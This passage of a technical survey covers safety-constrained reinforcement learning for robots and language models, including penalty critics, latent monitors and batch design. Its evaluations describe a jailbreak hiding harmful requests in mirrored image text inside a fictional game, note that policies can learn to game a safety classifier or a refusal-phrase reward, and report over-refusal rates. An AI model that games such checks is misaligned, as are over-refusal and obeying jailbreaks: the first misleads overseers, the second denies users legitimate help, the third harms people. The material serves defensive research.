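Here Q is the expected return, and J(u) measures how the corrected action changes with u. For an unsafe action, J(u) removes any part of the reward gradient that is perpendicular to the boundary. Only the second term can move the action in that direction, and it shrinks as the action approaches the boundary. In the example with w = 1, the second term's size is 1.0 at u = 1.5, 0.2 at u = 1.1 and zero at u = 1.0. The action therefore settles at the boundary instead of continuing to 0.6.

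Markgraf and colleagues' alternative is a *penalty critic*, which predicts all future corrections as well as the current one:

Q_pen(s, u) = E[hₜ + γhₜ₊₁ + γ²hₜ₊₂ + …], where h = w‖u − Φ(u)‖²

The update subtracts the gradient of Q_pen, which doesn't pass through the filter. Suppose an action of 1.0 leads to a state where the robot's next action needs a correction of 0.5, while an action of 0.6 does not. With γ = 0.99, Q_pen is about 0.25 at 1.0 and 0 at 0.6. The per-sample loss is zero at both, so within the safe set only the critic steers the policy away from actions that lead to later corrections.

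Markgraf and colleagues tested both signals on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each. With TD3, which uses a deterministic policy, both signals improved returns on every task. The penalty critic did better at balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor and managing a building's energy use, while the per-sample loss did better at navigating around obstacles. This fits the derivation, since the best action in the balancing tasks is often well inside the safe set, whereas the shortest route past an obstacle runs along the edge. The published comparison uses the best of four values of w for each method, so an operator who can't tune w may see smaller gains.

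The case for a critic is less clear when the policy outputs a probability distribution, as language models do. The policy's update uses the log-probability of the sampled action, so it needs no gradient through the filter. With A2C, a simpler algorithm related to PPO, the per-sample loss sometimes helped, but penalties on future corrections usually helped more. In navigation, every added signal slightly reduced the return.

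Although the per-sample loss is easy to write down, sending gradients through the filter with TD3 also made training take 3 to 12 times as long as treating the filter as part of the environment.

### Labels that look ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a similar loss to train a simulated four-legged robot with PPO. This *anticipation loss* is the average of ‖μ(s) − T(s, a)‖², where μ(s) is the mean of the policy's action distribution and T(s, a) is the filter's corrected version of the sampled action. It has a weight of 0.01 in the PPO loss and is meant to keep the policy's proposed actions close to what the robot does, so that the filter intervenes less.

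With noisy actions or sudden pushes, this robot completed more episodes than one trained with PPO alone or with a filter based on a one-step safety condition. However, Ju and colleagues didn't test their method without the anticipation loss, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from that loss.

Their filter is less short-sighted than the per-sample loss because its labels cover a period of time. A state counts as unsafe if the robot falls within a fixed number of steps. Later falls get less weight, 5% less for each step, because their link to the state is less certain. A period of half a second gave the best compromise. A full second tended to make the filter too cautious, which lowered returns and sometimes success.

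Ju and colleagues also compared their predictor with SafeFall, which divides each recording into safe, ambiguous and unsafe stretches at preset times. On flat ground, their predictor gave warning 30 steps before a fall, compared with 12 for SafeFall. It missed 8% of unsafe episodes, compared with SafeFall's 17%, but raised false alarms in 7% of safe ones, compared with SafeFall's 2%. Both predictors have a reported accuracy of about 62%, which is hard to reconcile with such low error rates, so these figures should be read with some caution.

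### Outcome labels or Bellman recursion

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) introduces BRT-Align, a system that uses a small network to predict, from a language model's internal state at each token, whether the response will turn offensive. Karnik and Bansal trained the same network in two ways, once on the final outcome of each response and once with each prediction learned partly from the next one, as a critic does.

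A separate classifier scores the text written so far as ℓ = 0.5 − (probability that it is offensive), so a score of zero or below counts as unsafe. With outcome labels, every token gets the score of the finished response as its target. With Bellman recursion, the target is

V(zₜ) = (1 − γ)ℓ(zₜ) + γ min(ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁))

where zₜ is the internal state at token t and γ is 0.99. At the last token, the target is simply the score. Suppose the scores over four tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The outcome target is 0.1 throughout, which counts as safe. Recursion gives about −0.2 for the first three tokens, because the minimum carries the worst score backwards.

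The table compares the two versions on five language models. A warning is the position of the first token at which the network correctly predicts an offensive response. Steering means changing the language model's internal state when the network predicts an offensive response. The last column covers only prompts whose responses were offensive without steering.

| Model | Offensive responses in one test set | Weight on unsafe examples | First warning: outcome labels; recursion | Safe after steering: outcome labels; recursion |
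|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12.4% | 2 | 13.5; 7.8 | 84.7%; 84.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 14.1% | 2 | 13.4; 10.2 | 70.6%; 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 10.3% | 2 | 14.4; 11.8 | 66.5%; 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 1.9% | 16 | 10.1; 7.4 | 28.6%; 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.1% | 32 | 28.9; 12.3 | 61.0%; 67.4% |

Recursion warned earlier on every model, but steering results were close on three of the five, with Falcon-7B the clear exception. On Llama2-7B, recursion caught 98% of offensive responses and wrongly flagged 25% of safe ones, compared with 96% and 16% for outcome labels. Some of its earlier warnings may therefore come from flagging more text in general. However, Karnik and Bansal judged each response by its final score, which works against recursion because an alarm about text that was offensive only in the middle would count as false.

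The recursive version also started from the weights the network had already learned from outcome labels, so it benefited from both the labels and recursion. An older method, RE-Control, also learns a value function, but its function estimates the safety of the finished text. When unsafe examples were weighted the same way, RE-Control caught almost no offensive responses from Llama2-7B, so recursion evidently doesn't guarantee a useful signal.

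When a classifier learns from the outcomes of many rollouts, its best prediction for a state is the share of rollouts from that state that ended in harm. A cost critic estimates the same quantity if it uses an indicator cost without discounting. In the five-step disk session, both would learn to predict 0.8 after the bad deletion list. Recursive training can reach the same estimate from fewer sessions, but errors in one prediction can spread to predictions for earlier steps.

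The weights on unsafe examples make up for their rarity. If Falcon-7B's training data had the same share of offensive responses as the test set, a weight of 16 would raise their share of the total weight from 1.9% to 24%. For gpt-oss-20b, a weight of 32 would raise it from 2.1% to 41%. The weighting stops the network from ignoring rare harm, but it also inflates the predicted risk. In a classifier that outputs probabilities, a weight of 32 turns a true risk of 2% into a predicted risk of about 40%. Inflated predictions may be acceptable for an alarm with its own threshold, but they would need recalibration before their average could be compared with a budget, as in Han's experiments.

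BRT-Align monitors and steers a finished model rather than training the policy. Using its predictions as a cost in reinforcement learning would create a new problem, because each policy update changes the internal states that its network takes as input. The policy could also end up with states that score well while its text stays offensive. A text-only classifier, such as the cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoids the first problem, but the policy could still learn to write offensive text that the classifier scores as safe.

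### Cloning weighted by risk

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to copy recorded actions, including any unsafe ones. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses a learned cost to reduce the influence of unsafe recordings. It starts from 50 trajectories known to be risky and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some risky, with no per-step rewards or costs.

The cost network assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1. To train it, SafeMIL draws one group of K trajectories from the risky set and another from the unlabelled set, then minimises −log σ(S_risky − S_unlabelled), where S is the average total cost of a trajectory in the group. The labels apply to whole trajectories, so the network has to learn from them how to distribute the cost over steps. Larger groups make the comparison more reliable. If 20% of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, a single draw has a 20% chance of being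 safe, while a group of 16 has a 97% chance of including at least one safe trajectory.

The policy then clones the unlabelled trajectories, weighting each by exp(−C/β), where C is its estimated total cost and β is a hyperparameter. With β = 2, a trajectory with a cost of 2 gets a weight of 0.37, and one with a cost of 6 gets 0.05. If the two trajectories take different actions in the same state, the cloned policy picks the riskier action 12% of the time, instead of the 50% that equal weights would give.

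Shrinking the weight on unsafe examples works in cloning, although shrinking a positive advantage did not stop the disk agent from deleting folders. Cloning fits the policy to the weighted proportions in the data, so actions with low weights get low probabilities. A positive advantage, however small, pushes the action's probability up at every update. But the cloned policy can't discover anything better than its recordings, and its risk falls to zero only if the weights on unsafe examples do.

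Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks with five random seeds. It was the safest imitation method on all three running and swimming tasks with speed limits, without losing reward. On the three navigation tasks, it did better on one and was roughly level with the other methods on two, although one other method was safer on PointCircle2. On the swimming task, safety improved with K and then levelled off. Weighting each step by 1 minus its estimated cost, instead of weighting whole trajectories, made little difference on the two tasks tested.

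### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Supervised training can also give the policy a safer starting point. Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-Reflect-Revise*, used it to teach vision-language models to check their own answers. A model with 72 billion parameters wrote 5,000 examples. Each contains some initial reasoning t, a first answer a₁, a reflection r and a revised answer a₂. For harmful requests, the reflection follows a written safety policy for that type of harm. The large model got up to five attempts at a safe revision, and the researchers discarded the examples that still failed. The supervised loss is

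−E[log π(t, a₁, r, a₂ | x)]

GRPO then trained the model for 40 updates. A safe revised answer earned a reward of 1.0, and a safe first answer earned 0.3. The model also earned rewards for format and for correct, helpful answers to ordinary questions. The table shows how often the seven-billion-parameter model responded safely to three kinds of jailbreak attack. The combined average comes from the three rates reported for the final model.

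| Training | Average over three attacks | Mirrored-image attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 81.6% | 59.5% |
| Supervised training alone | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Both | 98.9% | 97.0% |

Supervised training alone did better than reinforcement learning alone, most clearly on the mirrored-image attack, which hides a harmful request in mirrored text inside an image and presents it as part of a fictional game. The examples may have helped so much here partly because a policy that almost always answers unsafely gives GRPO few safe responses to reinforce. But the two stages used different data, and the supervised examples came from a much larger model that had written policies to follow. The ablation therefore shows that training on these examples worked better than this short run of reinforcement learning, and that combining the two worked best.

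The supervised loss also covers the first answer, which could be unsafe in the training examples. On the mirrored-image attack, fewer than 40% of the final model's first answers were safe, compared with over 90% after revision. Users see only the revised answer, so their protection depends on the revision. Revising also makes responses longer, about 1,380 tokens on this attack compared with 490 for the original model.

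Weng and colleagues warn that safety training can teach a model to recognise superficial signs of harm instead of harmful intent. Their results for MSR-Align, another supervised dataset of safety reasoning, fit this concern. After training on MSR-Align, the same seven-billion-parameter model responded safely to 99.6% of attacks that put harmful text in an ordinary image, but to only 53.7% of the mirrored-image attacks. The attacks also differ in the fictional game, so mirroring may not explain the whole drop.

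Relying on superficial signs can also cause over-refusal. Average scores on four general benchmarks fell from 51.4% to 45.5% with MSR-Align, but rose to 52.3% with Think-Reflect-Revise, which mixed ordinary questions into both stages. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning and contain few requests that merely sound harmful, so a good score is weak evidence that a model doesn't over-refuse.

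### When a label is enough

A supervised signal is often enough when harm is visible in a single step and labels are plentiful. For example, if the disk agent may delete files only in approved folders, a simple rule can label any number of delete commands by checking their paths, so a critic would add little.

Labels on single steps fail when the mistake comes before the harm, as with the bad deletion list in the five-step session. Correcting the final command would teach the agent to stop before deleting the project folder, but not to write better lists. Labelling every step with the session's outcome solves this if there are enough harmful sessions to learn from.

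Like a cost critic's predictions, outcome labels go out of date as the policy changes. If the agent later learns to review every list, a classifier trained on the old sessions still predicts 0.8 after a bad list, and training penalises a mistake that the agent now always repairs. Ju and colleagues keep old unsafe examples because falls become rare as the robot improves, and the predictor could otherwise stop recognising them. But some of those states may no longer be dangerous for the current policy. Labelling a sample of recent rollouts would show whether the old predictions still hold.

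## Composing batches from safe and unsafe examples

In the disk example, the cost separated response A from the other three because only A deleted the project folder. If all four responses had been harmless, the cost would have had no effect on that update, however large its weight. What a policy learns about safety therefore depends partly on which prompts are in the batch, how many responses each one gets, and which other tasks share the update.

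Training can mix safe and unsafe examples among the responses to one prompt, among the prompts in one batch, or over the course of a run. None of the experiments in this section changes only the batching while keeping the examples the same, so their evidence about batching is indirect. Some of the effects, however, follow from simple arithmetic.

### Groups without contrast

If each response breaks the rule independently with probability p, all G responses in a group have the same cost with probability

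pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

In such a group every response equals the group's average cost, so every cost advantage is zero.

| Violation probability | Groups without contrast, 4 responses | Groups without contrast, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 19% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.003% |

The figures for 98% are the same as for 2%. A prompt that almost always leads to harm gives as little contrast between safe and unsafe responses as one that almost never does. It is also more dangerous to train on, because the update then reinforces the most useful of the harmful responses.

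Larger groups help less than the table suggests because they use more samples. At a violation probability of 2%, 32 responses give an average of 0.62 groups with contrast when split into eight groups of four, and 0.55 when split into two groups of sixteen. At 50%, the smaller groups are clearly better, giving seven groups with contrast instead of two. For rare harms, the total number of responses matters more than the size of each group.

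A baseline from outside the group avoids the problem. If the average cost over the whole batch is 0.1, each response in an all-harmful group gets a cost advantage of +0.9. Lowering the probability of those responses raises the probability of responses the policy didn't sample, some of which may be safe. But provocative and harmless prompts then share a baseline, which makes the update noisier. The fixed negative advantage for unsafe conversations, described earlier, also works without contrast within a group.

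### Choosing prompts with mixed outcomes

The usual remedy is to sample each candidate prompt several times and keep those on which the policy is sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe. Han's vision-language experiments, for example, used the 130 of 598 candidate prompts with mixed outcomes.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a softer version of this selection for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They sample several responses to each prompt and define its difficulty d as 1 minus the average reward. After discarding the easiest prompts, they draw from the rest with probability proportional to

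exp(−(d − d*)² / (2s²))

where d* is the target difficulty for a model of that size and s sets how strictly the selection keeps to it. With d* = 0.5 and s = 0.1, for example, a prompt of difficulty 0.7 is about 14% as likely to be drawn as one of difficulty 0.5. With graded rewards, a medium difficulty doesn't ensure contrast, because every response might score 0.5. Selecting on the spread of the scores would be more direct.

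Training converged steadily on the selected prompts but did not converge on randomly chosen ones. This supports selecting prompts, but the comparison shows total reward during training rather than safety on new prompts.

#### The bias in the measured rate

Mining changes what the average cost measures. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 harmful requests. The policy never helps with 900 of them, helps with 60 half the time, and always helps with the remaining 40. Its violation rate on the pool is 7%, within a budget of 10%. Mining keeps only the 60 requests with mixed outcomes, where the rate is 50%, so λ rises as if the policy were far over budget.

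The bias can later reverse. If training lowers the rate of unsafe responses on the 60 mined prompts to 1% and doesn't affect the others, the policy appears to meet a 1% budget. The rate on the whole pool is still 4.1%, almost entirely because of the 40 prompts that mining discarded. Those prompts need supervised safe examples.

Chance also distorts the measured violation rates. A prompt with a true violation probability of 2% has a 15% chance of producing at least one violation in eight samples, and if it does, its measured rate is at least 12.5%. A mined set therefore has a higher measured rate when the developer selects it than when the policy answers the same prompts again.

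The simplest correction is to use the mined prompts for the policy update and a random sample of the original pool for the λ update. Another is to measure the violation rate separately for each type of prompt and weight each rate by that type's share of the pool. The mined set also needs renewing, because once the violation probability on its prompts has fallen to 5%, 81% of groups of four again have no contrast.

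### How many responses the cost estimate needs

Even an unbiased sample gives a noisy estimate of the violation rate. With n independent responses and a true rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 7.5 percentage points for 16 responses at a true rate of 10%. With the step size of 2 used in the earlier example, an error of that size moves λ by 0.15 in one update. There is also a 19% chance that none of the 16 responses breaks the rule, in which case λ falls by as much as it would for a perfectly safe policy.

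Responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, which makes the estimate less precise. With m responses per prompt whose costs have correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For four prompts with four responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 7.5 to 11.9 points. If the responses to each prompt always have the same outcome, the batch contains only four independent observations and the standard error is 15 points.

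A group-relative update needs several responses to each prompt for contrast, whereas the cost estimate is most accurate when every response comes from a different prompt. A developer can therefore generate a separate set of single responses for the λ update and leave them out of the policy gradient. With 64 such responses, the standard error is 3.8 points when 10% of responses are unsafe. Reducing it to 1 point would take 900 responses, so in practice the estimate usually has to combine several batches, which makes λ slower to react.

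Averaging an indicator cost over the whole batch, with benign prompts counted as zero, also makes the safety requirement depend on the mixture of prompts, even when the budget is fixed. With a budget of 10%, a batch in which half the prompts are harmful allows a violation rate of 20% on the harmful ones. If only a quarter are harmful, it allows 40%. Averaging the cost over harmful prompts alone prevents this.

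### When safety and task gradients conflict

Harmful and benign prompts in the same batch also share a single update. Let g_s be the direction that most improves safety and g_r the direction that most improves performance on reasoning tasks. If their inner product is negative, a small step along either direction worsens the other objective. The loss of reasoning ability from safety training is often called the *safety tax*.

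Sun and colleagues reduce it by *gradient projection*, which removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

When the two directions agree, the minimum is zero and g_s is unchanged. When they conflict, g̃_s is the closest direction to g_s that, to a first approximation, does not reduce reasoning performance. The update then adds g̃_s to a multiple of g_r.

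This projection protects reasoning but not safety. For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.6, 0.8), their inner product is −0.6. Projection changes g_s to (0, 0.8), and adding g_r gives (1, 0.8). The table shows how far this update and three alternatives move along each original direction.

| Update | Progress on reasoning | Progress on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients unchanged | 0.40 | 0.40 |
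| Project the safety gradient | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Project the reasoning gradient | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Project each against the other | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Projecting only the safety gradient almost stops progress on safety, because the reasoning gradient still has a component that opposes the safety gradient. With a stronger conflict, such as g_s = (−0.8, 0.6), the combined update would make the policy less safe. If the safety limit has priority, projecting the reasoning gradient instead makes more sense.

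Sun and colleagues prove that under their projection, any total loss of reasoning performance is limited to terms that depend on the square of the learning rate. The proof uses exact gradients, but training estimates them from a batch. To keep more of the safety gradient, they also drop the reasoning examples that conflict with it most. The projection then no longer accounts for these examples, which may be the ones that most need protection.

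The next table shows their results for a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. All the trained versions went through a short supervised stage on 100 prompts, then reinforcement learning. The reasoning-safety score combines the safety of the final answer with whether the written reasoning identifies the risk.

| Training | Safe responses to harmful requests | Reasoning-safety score | MATH-500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
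|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 31.7 | 92.8% | 39.8% |
| No general reasoning data | 98.3% | 61.9 | 90.6% | 30.1% |
| Mixed data, no projection | 98.9% | 68.7 | 90.6% | 32.5% |
| Mixed data with projection | 99.6% | 78.0 | 93.1% | 33.7% |

Mixing in reasoning problems affected mathematics performance only when projection was also added. The programming percentages correspond to 50, 54 and 56 of 166 problems solved by the three trained versions, and 66 by the starting model. The full method therefore did not remove the safety tax in programming, although Sun and colleagues describe the tax as effectively eliminated.

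The rise in the reasoning-safety score is also puzzling, since projection can only remove part of the safety gradient. Variation between runs might explain part of the rise, but the table doesn't show how much the scores varied. The first comparison doesn't test batching either, because the version without mixed data wasn't trained on the reasoning problems at all. To test batching, that version would have needed to train on them in a separate stage.

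### Mixed training or a separate safety stage

Many developers train a model for the task first and add a safety stage afterwards. The safety stage contains no task examples, so the model can lose task ability, and only a penalty for drifting from a reference model indirectly limits that loss. If the safety stage comes first, the model can become less safe during task training, because nothing in that stage preserves safety.

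In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. They mixed safe and unsafe examples from the start, combining 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 harmful requests in random order, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1. A correct answer to an ordinary question earned a reward of 1. For harmful requests, the reward depended on whether the answer was safe and how helpful it was within the safety policy, plus a small term for whether the search queries were safe. The table compares this mixture with training on the ordinary questions alone.

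| Model and algorithm | Training data | Harmful answers, plain requests (StrongREJECT) | Harmful answers, jailbreaks (WildTeaming) | Correct answers (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, PPO | Questions only | 36.3% | 87.3% | 38.3% |
| 7 billion, PPO | Mixed | 0.2% | 1.9% | 39.8% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | Questions only | 20.0% | 78.8% | 39.7% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | Mixed | 0.5% | 0.6% | 40.1% |
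| 3 billion, PPO | Questions only | 63.5% | 88.6% | 34.7% |
| 3 billion, PPO | Mixed | 15.0% | 48.9% | 33.4% |

The larger model became much safer with no clear loss of accuracy. The same mixture worked less well for the smaller model, which still gave harmful answers to almost half of the jailbreak prompts. Therefore, a ratio that works for one model may not work for another. The harmful training requests came from the same collection as the jailbreak test, which probably made that test easier.

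Mixing explains only part of how useful the safe answers were. When Zhan and colleagues gave the larger model a safe-or-unsafe reward, without credit for helpfulness or safe searches, PPO still lowered harm to 0.2% on plain requests and 0.3% on jailbreaks. But the model's safe answers to plain requests averaged 1.6 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.7 for the full method. Steady accuracy on trivia questions is only weak evidence against over-refusal.

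Zhan and colleagues chose mixed training because earlier work had found that a later safety stage reduces usefulness. Their main experiments don't compare the two schedules, so the results show that mixed training can work, but not that it works better. The danger of a task-only stage depends on the algorithm. Training on questions alone with PPO raised the larger model's harm rate on plain requests from 27.3% to 36.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 20.0%. This may be because GRPO had a five times stronger penalty on drift.

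#### Keeping the proportions steady

Training on task and safety prompts in separate stages can drive an adaptive multiplier, λ, to zero. A task-only batch contains no harmful prompts, so software that records its cost as zero will lower λ. With a step size of 2 and a budget of 10%, λ falls from 1.0 to zero in five updates and has to build up again when the safety prompts return. Leaving λ unchanged whenever a batch contains no harmful prompts avoids this.

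Random mixing can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In *SafeSearch*, 13% of the prompts are harmful, so 32% of random batches of eight prompts would contain none. Drawing a fixed number of harmful and harmless prompts for every batch keeps the gradient and the cost estimate steadier.

The influence of safety prompts can depend on the size of their rewards as well as their number. In the PPO runs, the final safety reward ranged from −0.75 to 2, while the reward for ordinary questions ranged from 0 to 1. A harmful request could therefore produce a larger update than an ordinary question, which partly made up for there being fewer harmful requests. Zhan and colleagues used a smaller scaling factor for GRPO, 0.1 instead of 0.5. But if GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, this factor cancels, just as λ can. The influence of the safety data then depends mainly on how many of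 its groups contain responses with different rewards.

A fixed ratio of prompts doesn't keep a fixed balance between safety and the task, because the number of groups that affect the policy changes during training. Suppose 13% of groups come from harmful prompts with an indicator cost, and 90% of those groups now contain only safe responses. If half of the ordinary groups still have contrast, safety prompts supply only about 3% of the groups that affect the policy.

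### Which benign prompts to include

Ordinary benign prompts, such as trivia and mathematics questions, preserve the policy's general ability, but they can do little to teach it when not to refuse. The policy learns that from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

In *SAVeR²*, the seven-billion-parameter model trained without borderline benign prompts in reinforcement learning refused 48% of the harmless requests in three over-refusal tests. Adding such prompts, with rewards for recognising that they were harmless and answering them well, lowered this to 22%. Unsafe responses rose from 1.0% to 4.0%, averaged over two safety tests. The safety scores in the paper's main comparison match those of the version without benign prompts, so those results come with a high rate of over-refusal.

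#### Matching benign prompts to harmful ones

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies why models refuse harmless requests after safety training. A *refusal trigger* is a harmless part of a harmful request that the model learns to associate with refusing. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents includes the harmless idea of getting documents out of a cabinet. If every training example that mentions filing cabinets ends in a refusal, the model may refuse to help someone open their own.

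Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training request while keeping the rest, and checked that GPT-4o would answer the result. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before safety training and 100% after supervised training on harmful requests alone. When benign examples had 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71% of them, and 45% of looser paraphrases that had less in common with the harmful originals.

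They then used the rewritten requests as benign training data and compared them with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. For supervised training, they compared 248 matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca. The next table shows average refusal rates over five benign tests and average attack success rates over three harmful ones. These averages come from the individual test scores because the paper's combined score for the same untrained model differs between its tables.

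| Training | Benign examples | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| Supervised | General | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Supervised | Matched | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | General | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Matched | 16.2% | 13.3% |

Matched examples reduced over-refusal in both supervised training and reinforcement learning, but also let more harmful requests through. On average, refusals stayed above their level before safety training, although Xue and colleagues describe the supervised result as below it. In reinforcement learning, the choice of benign examples lowered over-refusal by 19 points but raised harm by 11. An operator with a strict limit on harm could accept that trade-off only by also strengthening the penalty.

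A further supervised test varied only how closely the benign examples matched the harmful ones. With close matches, the model refused 21% of requests in a general conversation test. With two sets of looser matches, it refused 55% and 60%, while attack success on one harmful test fell from 8% to about 4%. This is good evidence that the content of the benign examples matters, but it doesn't show whether their arrangement in batches does. The tests detect refusals by searching for phrases such as an apology, so they can't distinguish a harmful answer from an evasive one.

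For the disk agent, a matched benign prompt would be a request to delete a particular project folder that the user no longer needs. Without such requests, the agent might learn never to delete project folders.

#### Published ratios

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained models that can look up written safety rules before answering. Both the supervised and reinforcement learning stages used about two harmful prompts for every five harmless ones that sound sensitive. The supervised stage had about 3,500 examples, and three in five of its harmless examples included a rule lookup.

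After supervised training, the four-billion-parameter model responded safely to 96.0% of harmful requests and refused 16.3% of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning raised the safe response rate to 98.9% and lowered the refusal rate to 6.0%. Much of the drop in refusals came from OR-Bench-Hard, where the rate fell from 47% to 6%, but the sensitive training requests came from the same benchmark family. On XSTest, a separate test, refusals fell only from 14% to 8%.

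The difference between the ratios of 2 to 5 here and 1 to 6.5 in *SafeSearch* is hard to interpret because one study used sensitive requests and the other used trivia. Interpreting a ratio requires knowing the type of benign prompt, the reward and the share of groups with contrast.

### Grouping related prompts

Some methods place related prompts together on purpose and add a comparison between them, which ordinary GRPO doesn't make.

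#### Harmful requests and their safe rewrites

Pan, Tian and colleagues, in *WALKSAFE*, pair each harmful request with a rewritten version that leaves out its riskiest parts. Their algorithm, Bi-GRPO, samples M responses to each version and scores them all for safety, helpfulness and format. It computes an ordinary advantage within the group and a second one from the differences between paired responses:

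Dⱼ = Rⱼ(safe) − Rⱼ(original)

A_inter,j = (Dⱼ − mean(D)) / std(D)

The final advantage is the average of the two terms. Subtracting the mean removes the preference for the safer group that Pan and colleagues intend the second term to create. If every response to the safe version scores 1 point more than its partner, every difference equals the mean difference, so the numerator is zero. Apart from scaling, the second term is each response's deviation from its own group's mean minus its partner's deviation from the partner group's mean.

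Each safe response is also paired with an arbitrary original response. Suppose the safe responses score 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, and their partners score 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The final advantages for the safe responses are 0.72, −1.50, 0.77 and 0.01. The last safe response scores below its group's average and would normally get −0.45, but its low-scoring partner raises its advantage to 0.01. Over many samples, these pairings mostly add noise.

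Replacing Bi-GRPO with ordinary GRPO made the results worse for all three small models tested. The average toxicity score, where lower is better, rose from 6.8 to 7.5, from 15.6 to 18.1 and from 3.3 to 3.4. Helpfulness scores fell proportionally more, from 2.6 to 1.0, from 1.0 to 0.3 and from 1.4 to 0.4. Bi-GRPO's published loss uses responses to the safe rewrites, so the benefit may come from these extra good answers rather than from the comparison. The paper doesn't specify whether ordinary GRPO also trained on the safe rewrites. The helpfulness score also appears to come from the model that supplied the training reward, which would favour a method that optimises that reward better.

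#### The same request in several contexts

A policy may refuse a plain request but comply when the same request is part of a role-play. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, address this by putting several versions of a request in one larger group. Some are *anchors*, such as multiple-choice questions, which a rule can grade reliably. Others are open-ended versions, including jailbreaks, which another language model has to judge. The policy generates three responses to each version, and GRPO compares only those three with one another.

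An extra loss, *anchor invariance regularization* (AIR), then compares the versions. For an open-ended version, it adds to the policy update a term proportional to

(average anchor reward − average open-ended reward) × rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ)

where rᵢ is the reward of response yᵢ. If the anchors average 0.9 and a jailbreak version averages 0.5, the loss reinforces the well-scored responses to the jailbreak with a factor of 0.4. If the jailbreak version averages 0.95, the factor is −0.05 and the loss discourages them slightly, on the assumption that the judge is too generous. The anchors themselves get no update from this loss, so training can't close the gap by making them worse.

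Wang and colleagues tested AIR on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of safety, moral and mathematical problems. The table gives the safety results, in which a request counts as fully correct only if the model handles every version of it correctly.

| Training | Familiar type of prompt, fully correct | New type of prompt, fully correct | New type of prompt, single versions correct |
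|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2% | 13.7% | 73.0% |
| GRPO with a penalty on any difference | 35.4% | 8.8% | 62.3% |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6% | 60.8% | 88.2% |

All three rows used the same prompt groups, so the improvement comes from the extra loss. Grouping related prompts in a batch evidently isn't enough to make a policy consistent, since ordinary GRPO trained on every version of each request and still handled only 14% of new requests correctly in all versions. The penalty on any difference between versions did harm, probably because it allowed training to lower performance on the reliable versions.

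AIR also depends on good anchors. A model could learn to pick the safe option in a multiple-choice question without applying the same judgement in free text. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge of open-ended answers with a rule that rewarded refusal phrases. The model trained with GRPO learned to satisfy the rule without becoming safe, whereas AIR recovered safe behaviour because the anchors were still scored reliably.

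#### Rare actions and the worst responses

The study of rule lookups by Wang and colleagues also introduces *inverse frequency policy optimization* (IFPO). During reinforcement learning, their model looked up the safety rules more and more often. IFPO counters this by giving more weight to the advantages of whichever behaviour is rarer in a group. If a response's behaviour occurs N times in a group of G, its weight is (G/N)^τ divided by the group's average of this quantity, then capped. With τ = 0.5, in a group of six lookups and two direct answers, each lookup gets a weight of 0.85 and each direct answer gets 1.46.

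On the four-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO and IFPO were about equally safe, at 99.1% and 98.9%. IFPO scored higher on general reasoning (79.1% compared with 76.5%) but refused more harmless requests (6.0% compared with 4.4%). Subtracting as little as 0.1 from the reward for a lookup on sensitive prompts worked badly, because the model stopped looking up rules for those prompts within 50 updates.

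IFPO balances lookups against direct answers, not safe responses against unsafe ones. Applying the same balancing to violations would give a single unsafe response in a group of eight a weight of about 2.2. But dividing by the group's standard deviation already gives a lone violation a normalised cost of 2.6, so combining the two adjustments could make rare violations dominate the update. A group with no violations would still have no contrast between safe and unsafe responses.

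Another way to emphasise unsafe examples is to train only on the worst part of each batch, as in the work on low-reward responses mentioned earlier. With 64 responses and a cut-off of 20%, the update uses about 13. If the violation rate is 10% and all the violations fall below the cut-off, roughly half of the selected responses are unsafe. This increases their influence without requiring more samples, but discards most of the useful, safe examples. The λ update still has to use the full batch, because the violation rate measured on the selected responses would be about 50% instead of 10%.

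### Building a batch

The following procedure uses 64 prompts with eight responses each, plus 64 single responses for measurement. The proportions are a starting point to adjust, because the studies above don't settle them.

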